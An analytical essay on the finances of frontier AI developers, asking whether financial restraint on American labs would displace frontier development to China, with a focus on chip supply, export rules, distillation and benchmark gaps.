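Anthropic's cash does not protect the companies that build for it. Freedom Bunker's article on QTS mentions lenders that are stuck with a short-term loan for a Texas project connected to Anthropic. If such lenders refused to fund the next building, Anthropic could pay its landlord in advance or lend it the money, but its own cash would then run out sooner. For example, replacing $20 billion of a landlord's loans would shorten the runway in the last row by almost four months.

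OpenAI's runway is much harder to estimate because it does not have to publish its cash balance. It has at most $87 billion from its March funding round. If its computing needs $31 billion a year of outside money, as estimated earlier, that would last at most 2.8 years, assuming computing costs stopped growing and all other costs were zero.

The estimate of how long OpenAI's money will last depends heavily on its revenue. According to Mint, the Financial Times reported in October that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion below what the company had signalled. If revenue were $20 billion a year lower than this estimate assumes, the money would last only 1.7 years. Faster growth in computing would shorten that further, although higher revenue or a new share sale could extend it. OpenAI has postponed its listing, so it may have to raise money from private investors again before it can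 sell shares to the public.

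## Whether development would move to developers that finance cannot reach

If lenders and investors held OpenAI back for a year, its customers would still want better models and Nvidia would still want to sell chips, so frontier development could shift to developers that the restriction doesn't slow. Such a shift is called displacement. It differs from leakage, in which the same borrower finds another lender.

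Displacement can be partial. If a financial rule made the developers it reached use $100 billion less computing a year, and other developers responded by using $30 billion more, displacement would be 30%. Total frontier computing would still fall by $70 billion a year.

### Where development could go

The smallest change would be a move from neoclouds to hyperscalers. If CoreWeave couldn't borrow to pay for its next chips, Nvidia could sell them to Microsoft, and OpenAI could rent them there. OpenAI would still train its models on the chips, but they would have a different owner. If Google bought the chips for its own research instead, some frontier development would shift from OpenAI to Google.

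A shift like this between American laboratories is probably the most likely kind of displacement. Anthropic's best model was almost level with OpenAI's in September, and Google can fund most of its AI spending itself.

Development could also move from listed companies to private or state-backed ones. A private laboratory avoids the SEC's reporting rules, as OpenAI does for now. But bank rules can still affect it if its investors borrow from banks, as SoftBank does. No government owns a leading laboratory outright, so a move to state-backed developers would mostly be a move to China.

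If OpenAI rented a data center in Abu Dhabi instead of Texas, American law would still apply to OpenAI. Development itself would move abroad only if a foreign developer built the leading models. The Gulf states have the money, but they need American permission to import the chips, and the whole Nvidia order from Saudi Arabia's Humain is only about 4% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The argument that development would move abroad therefore depends mainly on China.

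### The argument for displacement to China

The argument needs four premises:

1. Financial restraint would slow the leading American developers.
2. Chinese developers have enough money to keep going, or could get it.
3. They could turn that money into frontier models.
4. They would choose to.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a broader version of this argument in July, after the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, he said the United States can't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation.

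The displacement argument applies only to measures strong enough to slow the leading developers, as its first premise assumes. Anthropic has enough cash to pay its bills for more than two years without revenue, and guidance that cut banks' loans to CoreWeave would reduce OpenAI's computing by less than 1%. A measure that weak would give Chinese developers no advantage. But a rule that closed the bond and share markets to AI companies for several years would slow OpenAI, and probably Meta too.

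Chinese developers' finances are weaker than the size of their funding rounds suggests. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks the country's AI industry might not make a profit until 2030, because more than 1,100 language models are competing in a price war (Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). Z.AI's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. But lack of money is unlikely to stop China's strongest developers, since DeepSeek raised about $23 billion this year, and ByteDance and Tencent earn large profits from other businesses.

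### How many chips more money could buy

The third premise is the most doubtful, because Chinese developers can't buy enough advanced chips. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, can't make nearly enough to replace them.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its output will have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's total will therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

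If Chinese state banks lent developers an extra $10 billion to buy the Ascend 950DT, Huawei's best chip for training, the loan would pay for 500,000 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. Huawei will make only about 320,000 this year, so even if the developers used the loan to buy all of them, $3.6 billion would be left over.

Some of the money would only raise prices. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that demand had pushed up the price of another Huawei chip, the 950PR, by about 20%, and that production would probably fall short of orders. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, while ByteDance alone plans to spend at least $30 billion on AI infrastructure.

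The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply a processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. Many of this year's Huawei chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

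Over a longer period, money could expand the supply of chips. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, wants to increase its production of advanced chips fivefold in two years. Chinese state funds could therefore do more for AI developers by investing in chip and memory factories than by lending to the developers. But export controls also restrict the machines these factories need. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain around four years behind Nvidia until 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations also expects the gap in chip performance to grow.

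Financial restraint in America could loosen this limit by leaving more Nvidia chips unsold. If American buyers gave up 10% of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would free the equivalent of 2.3 million H100s, more than two and a half times Huawei's production. Hyperscalers with spare cash would probably buy most of these chips. But if a fifth reached Chinese developers, through smuggling or rented data centers, those chips would add about half as much computing power as Huawei makes in a year.

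### Rented chips and the November rule

Until this autumn, Chinese developers could avoid the export controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 restricts this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world that use American chip technology and give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power.

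The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on similar chips, so a developer at the limit would need about five months to repeat that run. A run using ten times as much computing would take more than four years. A developer could perhaps rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected data centers for experiments, but these would be a poor substitute for one large cluster.

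The rule allows licensed rentals above the limit. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centers already providing this service have 90 days to obtain a license. The government will decide case by case, so the rule's effect won't be clear until after the February 17 deadline. A later administration could also relax the rule.

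Some developers already expect delays. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but thinks the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to a person cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times. The person said chips in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot has also tried to rent more computing in Europe, where the same rule applies. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November and may now have to wait until 2027.

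These delays are better evidence about the third premise than any forecast. Neither company is known to have run out of money, and Z.AI began raising $5 billion in September.

Chinese developers are adapting to foreign restrictions. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 because it had failed to train it on Huawei's chips. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs well on those chips, but running a finished model is easier than training one. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that 2027 will be critical in determining whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects China to fall further behind in the near term but later become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.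 Developers bound by a financial rule might therefore face much stronger Chinese competition if the rule lasted until the 2030s than if it lasted two years.

### Power and researchers

China has fewer problems with electricity than with chips. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it has enough power to run less efficient chips. Permits and grid connections delay many American data centers.

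China also has skilled researchers. *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects essay on how Chinese laboratories keep pace, says the simplest explanation is that Z.AI is very good at building models. The company's first GLM model dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so a failure at one of them need not hold the country back. But they are competing for the same small supply of chips, and if the government wanted one to lead, it might have to take computing away from the others.

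### What followers take from the leaders

Chinese developers may also slow down when American ones do, because they learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI.

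Anthropic and OpenAI now try to block distillation of their models, and sources told Reuters that these safeguards have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes in the model's design. Both could have contributed, since a developer can improve its own design and still save months by copying another model's answers.

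The delays show that followers slow down when they lose access to the leaders' models. They don't directly show what would happen if the leaders kept selling their models but improved them more slowly. Followers could then keep learning through distillation until they had nearly caught up, but distillation would help them less in passing the leaders, because they would have no better model to copy.

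### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Recent test results differ on whether the gap is growing. In the spring CAISI said it was, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had found it roughly constant. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could reach nine months.

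| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, 4 at the least and 14 at the most |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| The Decoder, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| NDTV, citing Britain's AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months |
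| Mint, citing Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's model on LiveBench | 81.1 against 83.4, or 3% |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 against 65, or 28% |

The 3% gap in test scores is the best evidence that China is catching up. Lea says it was 15% earlier this year, and he takes the change as a reason to doubt that America can keep its lead. But when both models answer most questions correctly, a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in ability. In a harder test this summer, British and American government evaluators asked models to write attacks on 41 software flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best closed models took full control of the target program in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

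The ranking also changes quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap in late November, though a single new release could change it.

### A simple race

The time that followers need to catch up depends on the gap and on how much faster they improve:

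**months to catch up = 12 × gap in points ÷ (followers' yearly gain − leaders' yearly gain)**

The leaders have gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag equals about 4.7 points. The average gap Epoch AI measured this year between open and closed models was larger, at eight points, or about seven months of progress at the same rate. The two measures differ partly because new models raise scores in jumps. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the lag in months depends on whether a follower is compared with the leading model just above it, the one just below it or a smooth trend.

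| Leaders' yearly gain | Followers' yearly gain | Catching up from 4.7 points | Catching up from 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | Never | Never |
| 10 | 14 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 10 | 12 | 28 months | 48 months |
| 10 | 10 | Never | Never |

The second row shows what people who expect displacement have in mind. Restraint slows the leaders by 4 points a year while the followers keep their old pace, so the followers close an eight-point gap in two years. By then the frontier would have gained 20 points instead of 28. If the followers kept gaining 14 points a year after taking the lead, the frontier would stay eight points below its old path, a delay of about seven months. Even complete displacement would therefore only limit the delay to roughly the time by which the followers trailed at the start.

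Slowing the leaders from 14 points a year to 10 would take a very large cut in spending. Suppose half of their usual gain comes from multiplying spending by 2.4 each year, the historical growth in the cost of the largest training runs, and half from better methods and cheaper chips. To gain only 10 points, they would have to multiply spending by about 1.5 instead, which would leave it 39% below plan in the first year and 63% below in the second. A single 10% cut at every leading developer would delay the frontier by only about three weeks. The half-and-half split is a guess, but none of the narrower measures on banks or venture funds would cut spending by close to 39% at every leader.

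Followers may also slow down when the leaders do. Suppose a Chinese developer gains 6 points a year from its own research, plus one point a year from copying the leaders for every point it is behind. If it is eight points behind and the leaders gain 14 points a year, it also gains 14 and the gap stays the same. If the leaders slow to 10, the developer begins to catch up, but it gains less from copying as the gap narrows. The gap shrinks to 5.5 points after a year and eventually settles at four, where the developer also gains 10 points a year. To overtake the leaders, it would have to gain more than 10 points a year from its own research.

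Chip restrictions make this harder. If they halved the gain from the follower's own research to 3 points a year, the gap would settle at 7 points, only slightly smaller than at the start. The result depends much more on what followers can do without the leaders than on how much money they have.

### Whether Chinese developers would try to lead

A Chinese developer that could take the lead might still decide not to. Staying six months behind costs about a third as much as leading, by the earlier estimate, and followers can sell cheap models to customers who don't need the best ones. Alibaba, for example, might lower its spending. Chinese officials have also warned that AI threatens security and their ability to govern.

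But China has many developers. One of them might accept the cost for the prestige and customers, and the government might cover that cost. Beijing already pushes developers to use Chinese chips even when these slow them down, which suggests that it values independence more than the quickest commercial return. The fourth premise is therefore probably true of at least one developer, though that developer's chance of success would still depend on chips.

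### Evidence from carbon rules

Climate policy raises the same problem, because factories can move to countries where they don't have to pay for their emissions. In 2012 Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared several economic models of this effect. For every 100 tons that a group of rich countries cut, the models predicted that other countries would emit 5 to 19 tons more. In 2019 Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence in trade data on European manufacturing that Europe's carbon market had caused such a shift. But European companies received many of their permits free, so they had less reason to move than they would have had under a strict rule.

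These rates are much lower than the 100% that people who warn about China often seem to assume, but they may not apply to AI. The rate for AI could be higher, because a customer in Brazil can switch from Claude to Kimi in an afternoon, whereas cement is heavy and expensive to ship. It could also be lower, because a Chinese laboratory can't freely buy the chips that its American rivals use, while a cement maker in another country can buy a new kiln.
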